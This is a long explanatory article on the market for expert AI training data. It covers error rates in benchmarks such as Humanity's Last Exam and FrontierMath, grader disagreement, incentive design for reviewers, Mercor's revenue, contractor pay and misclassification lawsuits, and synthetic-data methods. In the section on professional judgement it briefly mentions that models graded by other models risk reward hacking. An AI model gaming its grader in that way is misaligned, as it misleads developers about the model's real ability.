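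The research laboratory FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. About 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues had experts recheck questions and estimated disagreement with the answers at 15.4% overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Counting a question as disputed whenever a single reviewer dissented gave 25%. Much of the gap between the published error rates may come from differences in how errors are counted.

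In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam and separated wrong answers from answers nobody could settle. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 (including some where only the worked solution needed repair), and left 689 as uncertain. A question was uncertain if the experts could not resolve their disagreement, or if settling it required unstated assumptions or knowledge the team lacked.

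Among questions that failed the first check, about 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of those in biology and medicine were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the team could not determine whether roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers were correct. The subjects differ partly because the team attempted repairs only in fields where independent people could reproduce a result, which excluded engineering and the humanities.

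It can be hard to tell a wrong answer key from a defensible one. One repaired question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. The question asked what share of drafts the main model would accept if it also wrote the drafts. The original key was "less than 1", because rounding differs slightly between computer operations, and the corrected key is exactly 1. Zhai and colleagues treat the original as a plain mistake, which it is in theory, but an engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware might still defend it.

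GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text questions whose wording or answer the team changed, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all the text questions. The team had used models' attempts to help find suspicious questions, so it was more likely to find errors that had lowered models' scores, although human experts made the final decisions.

### Disagreement between competent people

Most professional work has no answer key. *GDPval* contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by the experienced professionals described earlier and each reviewed by about five people. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation compared pieces of work without being told whether a person or a model had produced them. A single comparison took over an hour.

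Even so, two graders agreed only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the humans 66% of the time. The graders weighed structure, style and relevance as well as correctness, so two careful people could reach different verdicts. Physicians who marked HealthBench answers against specific criteria agreed at similar rates.

Developers often respond by collecting several opinions and averaging them. If b is the error that all graders share and s is the typical size of each grader's own, independent error, the average of n grades has an expected squared error of

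b² + s²/n

Adding graders reduces only the errors they make independently. For yes-or-no judgements, if each grader is independently wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. If all of them rely on the same outdated textbook, adding graders doesn't remove the errors it causes.

When professionals really disagree, averaging their votes hides the disagreement. Suppose 60% of tax lawyers would advise a client to take an aggressive position and 40% would advise against it. A majority of three randomly chosen lawyers would favour the aggressive advice 65% of the time, and a majority of a hundred would favour it almost always, so the label would look certain even though the profession is divided. A reward model trained on the individual votes would learn that the aggressive answer wins 60% of the time, which is a gap of about 0.4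 in the scores r. Trained on large majorities, it would learn a much bigger gap, and the main model would learn to give one side's advice without mentioning the other. Collecting many votes works well for correcting slips, but on contested questions the developer should keep the votes separate.

### When a small, careful set is worth more

How much is accuracy worth in extra data? Suppose that without slips, experts would prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and that a share ε of the recorded choices is accidentally reversed. With ε at 20%, A wins only 56% of the recorded choices (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Its lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 6, or by the factor 1 − 2ε. The number of choices needed to detect a lead grows with one over its square, so the buyer needs more choices by the factor

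1 / (1 − 2ε)²

This is about 2.8 at an error rate of 20% and 1.2 at 5%, so one choice made at the 5% rate is worth about 2.25 made at the 20% rate. If the more careful work costs three times as much, the larger, less accurate set is better value. This calculation assumes that errors are random. If graders consistently favour long answers, collecting more of their choices will train the model to write long answers more reliably.

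Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, directly compared small and large training sets using five datasets of 178 to 32,561 examples. Training on the best 20% of the data beat training on all of it, equally weighted, by 47%. But when none of the data was corrupted, their method did best by keeping everything, because selecting a subset discarded useful examples. The datasets consisted of images and tables of figures, which are far simpler than a lawyer's memo, and the models were not language models.

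For language models, the rubric experiments described earlier suggest that a small dataset can be effective, since Mehta and colleagues got a large improvement from fewer than a thousand expert-written tasks. Pretraining already covers much of the subject matter, so a few hundred good tasks may be enough to change how a model uses that knowledge.

A model can't learn from a small dataset what the dataset doesn't contain. GDPval's full set has 30 tasks for each occupation, which its creators call a limited first cut, and even 30 perfect tasks would miss most of what an accountant does in a year. Adding data is also better than improving its quality when the existing data is already clean, or when errors are random and further examples are cheap. Pretraining can discard most of its data because the pool is so large. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025)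 cites a project that discarded 99% of its web text and still had a large amount left.

### Why money alone doesn't buy quality

Buyers who need an expert usually can't tell at a glance whether the expert's work is good, so they tend to pay for something easier to measure, such as the number of tasks finished. Suppose a contractor gets $150 for a rubric. She earns $50 an hour if she spends three hours thinking it through, but $300 an hour if a chatbot drafts it and she tidies it up in 30 minutes. Paying her by the hour removes the incentive to rush but gives her a reason to work slowly, and she can still use the chatbot.

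Santy and colleagues cite evidence that people on data platforms already use language models to finish tasks faster. A buyer who receives such work pays a professional's rate for what a model could already produce. Repeated training on model output can also damage later models. And if several graders consult the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, so b grows while s falls. The graders will agree more even though their judgements are worse, so a buyer who checks quality by measuring agreement will think it has improved.

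Santy and colleagues acknowledge that higher pay often produces better work, but argue that relying on it can backfire. In one experiment, preschool children who liked drawing drew less in their free time after researchers promised and gave them a reward for it. The pictures they made for the reward were also rated slightly worse than the other children's. In Santy and colleagues' account, payment on data platforms gradually replaces interest in the work, and buyers then raise pay and tighten control while contributors concentrate on speed. They contrast this with Wikipedia, whose editors work carefully without pay, and recommend tasks that people would want to do well.

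Children's drawings are very different from well-paid legal work, and few people would write thirty rubric criteria as a hobby, however well designed the task is. For expert data, the more useful part of the argument is that contributors respond to what the buyer actually rewards. Humanity's Last Exam rewarded questions that models got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key easily meets that condition.

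### Paying only for proof

Zou (2026), in *Brave New Data*, asks how a buyer should pay an expert whose opinion and effort are both hidden. One of the paper's examples is the review behind SWE-bench Verified. A firm must decide whether to include a task, and it loses 1 if it includes a flawed task or excludes a sound one. An engineer has a private estimate, p, of the probability that the task is flawed. The firm doesn't know p and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

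The engineer states her opinion and then looks for proof, either that the task is flawed or that it is sound. She chooses an effort q between 0 and 1, which costs her kq²/2, so a higher k means that searching is more expensive. If she looks for a flaw, she finds proof with probability pq. She can keep the proof to herself but cannot forge it. If the firm pays W for proof of a flaw, her expected gain is

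p × q × W − kq²/2

and her best effort is q = pW/k, or 1 if that comes to more than 1. She works harder for a larger reward, and also when she expects to succeed.

The firm often wants her to look for evidence against what she expects. Suppose she is 80% sure the task is sound, so the firm will include it. Proof that it is sound wouldn't change that decision, but proof of a flaw would prevent a mistake. Looking for proof of soundness helps the firm only if she looks so hard that finding none would lead it to exclude the task. In the model, that takes an effort above 0.75.

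If the firm knew the engineer's opinion, it could pay her only for a result she didn't expect. But it has to ask her, and she can claim the opposite opinion to be paid for the proof she expects to find. Paying some engineers more than others for the same proof also fails. To keep them honest, the firm would have to pay more to those who think the proof more likely, and they are the ones it is least worth paying more. Zou proves that the firm can do no better than a fixed price list, which ignores the stated opinion and pays nothing when the engineer discloses nothing. The firm still uses her opinion when it decides about the task.

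What goes on the list depends on k. The rewards below follow from Zou's equations, in units of the cost of a wrong decision.

| Cost of searching, k | Reward for proof of soundness | Reward for proof of a flaw | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.088 | Look for what they expect, mostly at full effort |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.284 | All look for flaws; those at least 70% sure of one work at full effort |
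| 0.40 | 0 | 0.072 | All look for flaws, none at full effort |

When searching takes little effort (k below about 0.10), equal rewards are best. Each engineer looks for what she expects to find, but a small reward makes her look so thoroughly that finding nothing is nearly as informative as finding proof, so the firm loses little by letting her choose what to look for.

As searching becomes more expensive, the engineer looks less thoroughly and the firm learns less from her silence. If the firm rewarded proof of flaws and proof of soundness equally, it would pay mostly for proof of what it had already been told. If it rewards only proof of flaws, engineers who expect a sound task look for flaws instead, and anything they find will change the decision. At the point where the firm switches to a single reward, that reward rises from 0.161 to 0.185, but the chance that the firm pays anything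 falls from 73% to 45%. Its expected payment drops from about 0.118 to 0.083, which exactly offsets the loss from more wrong decisions. The two kinds of proof are symmetric in the model, so the firm could equally well reward only proof of soundness.

The best reward drops suddenly once k rises above about 0.28. When k is 0.40, an engineer who is 80% sure of a flaw searches with an effort of only about 0.14, and the firm will reject the task whether or not she finds proof. The firm pays for some useless discoveries because the same offer also brings in useful ones from her colleagues.

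The result depends on proof that nobody can fake. This is realistic in software, where anyone can run a valid solution and see it fail the tests, which shows that the tests are flawed. A GDPval grader who prefers one sales presentation to another has no such proof to sell, and a chatbot can write a plausible justification for either choice. The model also assumes that the expert doesn't care what the buyer decides, which may not hold if the data will help automate the expert's own occupation.

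### Weighting data by contributor

A buyer who cannot check every item can at least keep track of who supplied it. Zahn and colleagues give each example a weight

w = q × v × r × T

where every factor lies between 0 and 1. Here q measures how closely the example agrees with similar ones about how to adjust the model's numbers. The factor v records whether anyone has verified the data, r is the contributor's reputation, and T falls as the data ages. They suggest a v of 0.8 to 0.9 for peer-reviewed data and 0.2 to 0.3 for data that only its contributor vouches for. A new contributor starts with an r of 0.3 to 0.5. If v and r are both 0.8, their product is 0.64. With a v of 0.1 and an r of 0.15 it is 0.015, so the example counts for about a fortieth as much.

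Judging contributors by all their work, rather than judging each example separately, helps most when the errors are subtle. A slightly wrong label is hard to spot on its own, but a few hundred from the same person may show a pattern. In these experiments, when bad examples were hard to detect, judging whole contributors improved results 1.3 to 5.3 times as much as judging single examples.

When the reputation scores v and r were random noise, however, multiplying the factors gave results up to 85% worse than a standard method that uses only agreement between examples. Zahn and colleagues therefore added two checks. If every contributor scores well on v and r, the program weights all the data equally. If some score badly, it uses v and r only where they correlate sufficiently with q; otherwise it uses q alone.

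Relying on agreement can also fail, because the best expert in a group may be the one who disagrees. In the Reddit dataset that Surge rechecked, a labeller who understood American slang would have disagreed with colleagues who read it as anger, and a low q would have reduced her influence. Her reputation could correct this only if someone competent had independently checked the work that earned it, and the buyer would have to pay for that check too.

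## Who pays for expert data, and who earns from it?

A few AI developers pay for most expert data. They usually buy it through intermediaries, which recruit the experts, assign and check their work, and keep part of the price.

The best-known intermediaries are Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake AI and micro1. Since 2016, Scale has recruited people to label images and, later, to write and rate chatbot answers. Handshake AI finds students, graduates and professionals for technical projects, and micro1 vets people with credentials in law, medicine, engineering and finance. General platforms are also using more experts. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British site for data work. It also reports that "data annotator" ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs.

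Some buyers also own part of a supplier. In June 2025, Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale for a large minority stake, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion.

### Mercor's accounts

Mercor's finances are the easiest to follow because The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* drew on the company's financial documents. They show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% of the half-year's revenue, or roughly $559 million, came from model developers. The main customers were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

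Foody said that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). Sacra, a research company that covers private firms, estimates that it reached $3 billion by the end of October. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than what customers have paid over the past year. For example, Sacra's annualised figure for the end of 2025 was $760 million, about twice what Mercor took in that year.

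Mercor's gross revenue is everything its customers pay it, including the part it passes on to its contractors. About two thirds goes to the contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor still has to pay for staff, computing and other overheads out of that margin, so the margin is not profit.

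In November 2026 Foody announced that investors had put $750 million into Mercor at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. By Sacra's October estimate, the new valuation is about 7 times Mercor's annual gross revenue but 20 times what it would keep after direct costs. Investors evidently expected growth, a larger margin, or both.

### Following $100

Of every $100 a developer spends with Mercor, about $67 goes to the experts and Mercor keeps about $33, based on second-quarter figures. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, so some of the developer's money may well return to AI developers as payment for using their models.

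Mercor's forecasts to investors, which 茄子 also reports, imply a very different split by 2030.

| Period | Direct costs, mostly experts' pay | Left for Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $73 | $27 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $67 | $33 |
| 2027 (forecast) | $54 | $46 |
| 2030 (forecast) | $44 | $56 |

Mercor attributes the expected rise in its margin to its growing size and a change in what it sells. It could raise the margin by paying experts less per hour or by selling products that take fewer hours of human work per dollar of revenue. Several customers can use the same data, and Mercor's website advertises "off-the-shelf data" as well as work made to order. If Mercor sold a data set that cost $67 in experts' pay to one customer for $100 and to another for $50, its margin would be 55%, and experts on one-off contracts would earn nothing from the second sale. Total pay to experts could still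 rise if sales grew fast enough.

The owners' gains are mostly on paper. In July, Nieva (2026) estimated in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* that a funding round at a $20 billion valuation would leave each of the three founders with about $4.3 billion. Their combined stakes would equal nearly nine years of contractors' pay at the rate Mercor reported in August, just over $4 million a day. Contractors receive cash for finished work, while the value of the founders' shares depends on profits Mercor has yet to earn. The November round also let employees sell shares, though Mercor has not disclosed how much of the $750 million went to them. Mercor classes its experts as contractors, not employees.

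Mercor depends on a few customers, which limits what it can charge. If a developer negotiated a 10% discount and Mercor absorbed all of it, Mercor's share of each $100 billed would fall from $33 to $23, a drop of 30%. If Mercor passed the whole discount on to the experts, they would get $57 instead of $67, a 15% pay cut. Mercor therefore has a strong reason to pay experts no more than it must, at least for skills it can easily find elsewhere.

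Mercor is also looking for other customers. It already lists financial companies such as Citi and Ramp, and predicts that startups and large corporations together will bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028. It also hopes to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Having more buyers would give Mercor more leverage when it negotiates with OpenAI or Anthropic. Experts would gain leverage too only if the new customers also hired through rival intermediaries, or directly.

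### What the experts earn

In October 2026, recruiters were offering $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by PYMNTS. An advertised rate applies to particular work and comes with no guaranteed number of hours. An attorney who got 10 hours a week for two months at $400 an hour would earn about $32,000, and then might wait months for another project.

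Mercor's totals suggest that many contractors get few hours or much lower rates. The Star reports that the company pays its $4 million a day to 30,000 people, an average of about $133 each. The attorney would earn that in 20 minutes and the software engineer in a little over an hour. Foody says Mercor's network contains more than five million experts, so the company pays well under 1% of them on any one day and has many possible replacements for an expert with a common skill.

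*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether this work pays better than an expert's usual job. It uses records from micro1 on more than 1,000 professionals to compare each person's hourly rate on the platform with the hourly pay they reported for their main job. On average, the platform paid roughly 15% to 25% more. People in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials earned 35% to 50% more, while those doing common tasks earned almost nothing extra.

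Harder tasks paid more, even among people with similar qualifications. Esposito and Zhang divided the tasks into four groups by difficulty, using experts' ratings, completion times and how much the quality of the work varied. After they controlled for field, credentials and experience, the premium for the hardest group was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest. In law, the well-paid tasks involved interpreting statutes or arguing without a direct precedent, and in medicine they involved patients with unusual symptoms.

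Experts seem to earn a premium per paid hour, but mainly those who can do the hard tasks. However, micro1 sells these experts' labour and gains if customers and recruits believe that expertise is scarce and well paid. The sample also consists of people who chose to work on the platform, and those who would have lost money by joining had less reason to do so.

An hourly premium can also disappear once unpaid time is counted. If p is the premium and u is the number of unpaid hours for each paid one, the premium over all the hours spent is

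(1 + p) / (1 + u) − 1

Suppose a lawyer earns 20% more per hour for data work than in her main job, but spends one unpaid hour on applications, training or waiting for every five paid hours. Averaged over all six hours, her pay is the same as in her main job. With a 50% premium she would be 25% ahead, and with no premium she would be 17% behind. If she gives up a job with health insurance and a pension to do the work, rather than doing it in the evenings, she needs a larger premium to break even.

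### Why hard tasks pay more

Esposito and Zhang explain the premium with a theory of tests. A test question helps to compare the leading models only if some of them fail it and others pass. They write the usefulness of a question as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how far developers or their models already know the question. If φ(x) = e^(−x²), for example, a fresh question (z = 0) of difficulty 5 has a usefulness of 1 when the models' ability is also 5, 0.37 when it reaches 6, and about 0.02 when it reaches 7. If the question has also half leaked (z = 0.5), each of these numbers halves.

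Buyers therefore need harder questions as models improve. The theory assumes that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because fewer people can write it. A useful author must know the field, use judgement that nobody has turned into rules, understand how models fail, and design tests well. Ten thousand ordinary experts would write many questions that the models could already answer.

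The micro1 data fits the assumption that harder tasks cost more, but it doesn't show that the price rises as models improve. Researchers would have to track pay over several years to show that. The formula also implies a risk for experts. A specialist whose hardest questions are at level 5 has a valuable skill while models are at level 5, but has very little to sell as a test writer once models reach level 7. Esposito and Zhang expect lasting demand for the small group at the top, but the members of that group could keep changing. How long the demand lasts also depends on how well machine-made data can replace experts' data.

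The same paper argues that the market funds too few good tests. Suppose a new test would be worth $10 million in total to those who rely on it, including regulators and companies choosing a model, but its producer could collect only $2 million of that. If the test cost $3 million to make, nobody would build it for profit. Firms that do pay for tests also have an incentive to favour skills their own models are good at. Esposito and Zhang recommend independent bodies that keep the questions secret, publish their methods, and get steady public or similar funding.

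### Conditions of work

Katya, the former content marketer, found that a project can stop without warning and that the client's identity can stay secret. Developers have commercial reasons to hide what they are buying, but the secrecy makes it hard for contractors to judge what their work is worth to the client.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 lower-paid data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% waited more than eight hours, and only 30% said they earned anything for that time. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

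Workers in the survey also described conditions that could lower the quality of the data. About 87% said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to a time estimate said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey's organisers campaign for these workers, and its 160 respondents can't represent the whole industry. They included people who rate search results for Google, so the figures describe the older, lower-paid kind of data work better than they describe the work of a lawyer on $400 an hour. Such a lawyer may also work without guaranteed hours or an employer's benefits, though.

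Contractors also take a risk when they hand over personal information. In spring 2026, attackers reached Mercor through another company's software and exposed sensitive data on thousands of contractors, according to teiss' *Mercor faces class-action lawsuits after data breach exposes contractor information*. Bindley (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that contractors had filed at least seven proposed class actions by late April. Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach and had not returned by July. Contractors on Meta projects could therefore have lost both privacy and income, although Mercor's total revenue kept growing.

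### Are they employees?

Intermediaries generally treat the experts as independent contractors. In the United States, contractors usually have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks, and they pay the employer's share of payroll tax as well as their own. The employer's share is 7.65% of pay for most workers, which would be about $5 on the $67 in the example above. That is nearly a sixth of what Mercor keeps, and it doesn't include any overtime or benefits.

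The lawsuit that has gone furthest is against Scale. Steve McKinney, a former contributor, filed it in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, that Scale docked pay when tasks took longer than its estimates, and that it moved people to lower-paid projects without warning. Clarkson Law Firm represents the workers, and its page *AI Taskers and Trainers* adds complaints about unpaid training and about having no way to appeal automated decisions.

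California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business of the same kind. The second condition is hard to prove for a company that sells training data and hires people to make it. But California applies a looser test to many practising lawyers, doctors and accountants, so some of the best-paid experts might have a weaker case for employee status than an ordinary annotator.

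Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle them, without admitting liability. The settlement, which has preliminary court approval, covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether the workers were employees, and other companies can still argue that theirs are not.

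Two of its competitors face similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a proposed class action in California accusing Surge of deliberately misclassifying annotators to save on labour costs. Clarkson, which brought the case, reports no outcome. Koo's *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (2026) reports that a worker sued Mercor in a Texas federal court in May 2026, alleging that it had misclassified more than 30,000 people. Morse's *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (2026) reports that Mercor asked the judge in June to send the dispute to arbitration. In this private procedure, workers usually have to bring their claims one at a time, and many contractors would have too little at stake to do that.

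### Why people take the work, and what the companies promise

Workers told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they valued the work's flexibility and how easy it was to get into. A doctor can grade answers at home after a shift, and someone caring for a relative can stop when needed. For a specialist with rare skills, the higher hourly pay may be reason enough to do it. Others, such as Katya and the underemployed writers and jobless graduates Bianet described, have poor alternatives.

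In the union survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. Accepting the work can still be reasonable for each of them. If a contractor refuses, the intermediary can probably find someone else with similar knowledge, so she loses the fee without protecting her occupation.

The companies describe a better future. Foody calls this a new category of work and argues that demand for specialised knowledge will grow as models become more capable. He says a model needs to know both how a task is generally done and how a particular company does it, and that the United States alone has more than 800 occupations that include work on which nobody has yet tested models. This account of where the next few years of orders might come from is at least plausible, though it is also the case Mercor makes to investors.

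Wolfe and Dangol sorted what the companies' heads said by whether it concerned the expertise of AI, of individual people, or of institutions, according to Rutgers. They likened the future described in these statements to low-wage gig work. Dangol objected that companies are investing tens of billions of dollars in this future with little public input.

Wolfe argues that, for generations, expertise has given people who started without money a way into a comfortable middle-class life, and that public universities have depended on that promise. He worries that if the companies succeed in selling expertise cheaply without the expert, students may no longer recover the cost of years of training. Foody could still be right that demand for expertise will grow, but Mercor itself forecasts that the people who supply it will receive a smaller share. Some proposals would pay them royalties to increase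 that share.

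## Can machine-made data replace the experts?

Experts' time is expensive, so developers try to get more training examples from each hour. They also train models on tasks that a computer can generate and check with little help from experts. Both approaches work well in mathematics and programming. In fields like law and design, no program can reliably tell good work from bad, so people are much harder to replace.

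### Multiplying a little expert work

One method starts with a few expert-written tasks, called seeds, and has a model write variations on them. A tax question about a married couple in Ohio might become one about a widow in Texas who rents out a house. In the Self-Instruct project of 2022, Yizhong Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 expand 175 human-written tasks into about 52,000 instructions. In a sample of 200 that they checked, the instruction made sense 92% of the time, but the whole example, including the answer, was valid only 54% of the time. Experts are therefore useful both for writing the seeds and for checking the variants, since changing the state in a tax question can change which law applies.

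A model can also rephrase existing documents, for instance by turning a textbook chapter into questions and answers. Pratyush Maini and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding rephrased web pages made pretraining about three times as fast. The knowledge in the rephrased text still comes mostly from the people who wrote the originals.

In a third method, a model attempts each task many times, and the developer trains it on the attempts that pass a check. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) mentions checks against known answers, automated checks such as running code, and judgements by another model. People usually supply the answers or write the tests. A stricter check doesn't always produce a better model, partly because fewer examples pass it.

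In distillation, a weaker model learns from a stronger one's answers. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own models, and the small models became very good at mathematics for their size. A company that distils a competitor's model benefits from expert data the competitor paid for. But someone has to train the stronger model first, so distillation mostly spreads existing expertise.

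Reward models similarly extend experts' judgements to more answers, but the experts are needed again when the main model starts writing answers unlike the ones they judged.

### From 200 tasks to 16,000 solutions

Suppose experts write 200 tasks, each with a way to check the answer. A model writes 50 variants of each, making 10,000 tasks, and attempts every variant 16 times. If 10% of the 160,000 attempts pass, the developer has 16,000 accepted solutions, or 80 for each task an expert wrote.

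Errors in the seeds multiply too. An impossible check wastes 800 attempts if all the variants inherit it. If a check is too easy and passes 60% of attempts, its seed contributes 480 accepted solutions instead of 80. That one task makes up 0.5% of the seeds but supplies 2.9% of the training data. In general, the share of the data that comes from seeds with lax checks is

f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

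Here f is the share of seeds with lax checks, a is the pass rate on those seeds and b is the pass rate on the others. If 5% of the seeds have lax checks, they supply 24% of the data. An error rate of 5% would be low compared with the rates found in the audited coding tests described earlier.

The developer can reduce the damage by keeping only one solution per variant. A lax seed then contributes at most 50 solutions and a sound one about 41, but the total falls from 16,000 to roughly 8,000.

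Even with perfect seeds, the check can make mistakes. Suppose 10% of the attempts are correct and the check accepts all of them, along with 5% of the incorrect ones. The developer then gets 16,000 correct solutions and 7,200 incorrect ones, so 31% of the accepted data is wrong. If half the attempts had been correct, the same check would have accepted only 4,000 incorrect solutions, or about 5% of the accepted data. An imperfect check therefore does the most harm on tasks the model usually fails, which are often the ones where it most needs training.

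### Training with almost no human examples

Programs learned to play board games well with very little human help. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from about 30 million positions in human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began in 2017 with only the rules. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

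Self-play suits these games because it takes almost no effort to determine the winner from the rules. The opponent also improves as fast as the player, so neither side wins every game and there is always something to learn.

Answers in mathematics and code are also easy to check. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it any demonstrations. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the model's score on a competition for strong high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, which the check on the final answer did not penalise. DeepSeek began training its R1 model with a few thousand readable examples that people had helped clean up.

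People still had to write R1-Zero's problems, but Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, has a single model write small programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle leaves out the program, its input or its output, and the model has to work out the missing part. If the output is missing, the model predicts it, and a computer runs the program to check.

The model also earns a reward for writing a puzzle, equal to 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or zero if every attempt fails. A puzzle that it solves in 2 of 8 attempts earns 0.75, while one it solves in 7 of 8 earns 0.125. Training therefore favours puzzles that are hard but not impossible. The system began with one trivial example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model has 7 billion adjustable numbers. On coding and mathematics tests, it scored on average 1.8 points higher than the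 best comparable models, which had trained on tens of thousands of curated examples. It still depended on people, who wrote the text used in its pretraining and the Python interpreter.

Without such an interpreter, the answers a model trains on can become less accurate, as happened with R-Zero, a system from later in 2025. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, another answers each of them several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Over three rounds the questions became harder, and the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%.

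### Why professional judgement is harder to check

A computer needs at most 30 seconds to run a FrontierMath answer. In GDPval, a professional needed over an hour to compare pieces of work on one task. At an hour each, marking the 160,000 attempts in the example above would take 80 years of full-time work. A developer at that scale has to use a model to grade them, which brings back the risk of reward hacking.

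Some professional work does get a clear verdict, but too late to be much use for training. A court may rule on a contract clause years after a lawyer drafted it, and only on the version the parties signed. If a model wrote 16 versions of the clause, the ruling would cover at most one of them.

Most occupations include both kinds of work. A program can check that an accountant's totals balance, but deciding how much to set aside for unpaid debts takes judgement. Developers can automate the training for part of a job, but they still have to pay experts for the rest.

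### How quickly models used up FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Its hardest section, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, mathematicians earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. At that price, 50 problems would cost $375,000. The contributors had to discuss the work on the messaging app Signal because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the questions.

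Thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley in May 2025 to finish the set. One of them, Ken Ono, gave the model a question that number theorists would have considered open, and the model solved it in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten questions it could not solve.

When the benchmark launched in July, o4-mini led with 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The two most recent scores below come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

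| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | original | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | revised | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | revised | 97.6% |

The last score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, so Tier 4 could measure progress among the best models for only about 14 months.

Part of the jump from 38% to 83% came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the original set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would mean it solved about 61% of the other 31 problems. In that case, the repairs would account for about half the jump.

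OpenAI could also see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set. That access doesn't seem to explain the scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the ones Epoch had kept back, although the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored 87.8% on the revised set.

Epoch's next test needs much less work from mathematicians. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Models submit proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, so nobody had to know the answers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures. A public library already had Lean versions of 50 of them, and AI wrote the rest, which Bloom reviewed.

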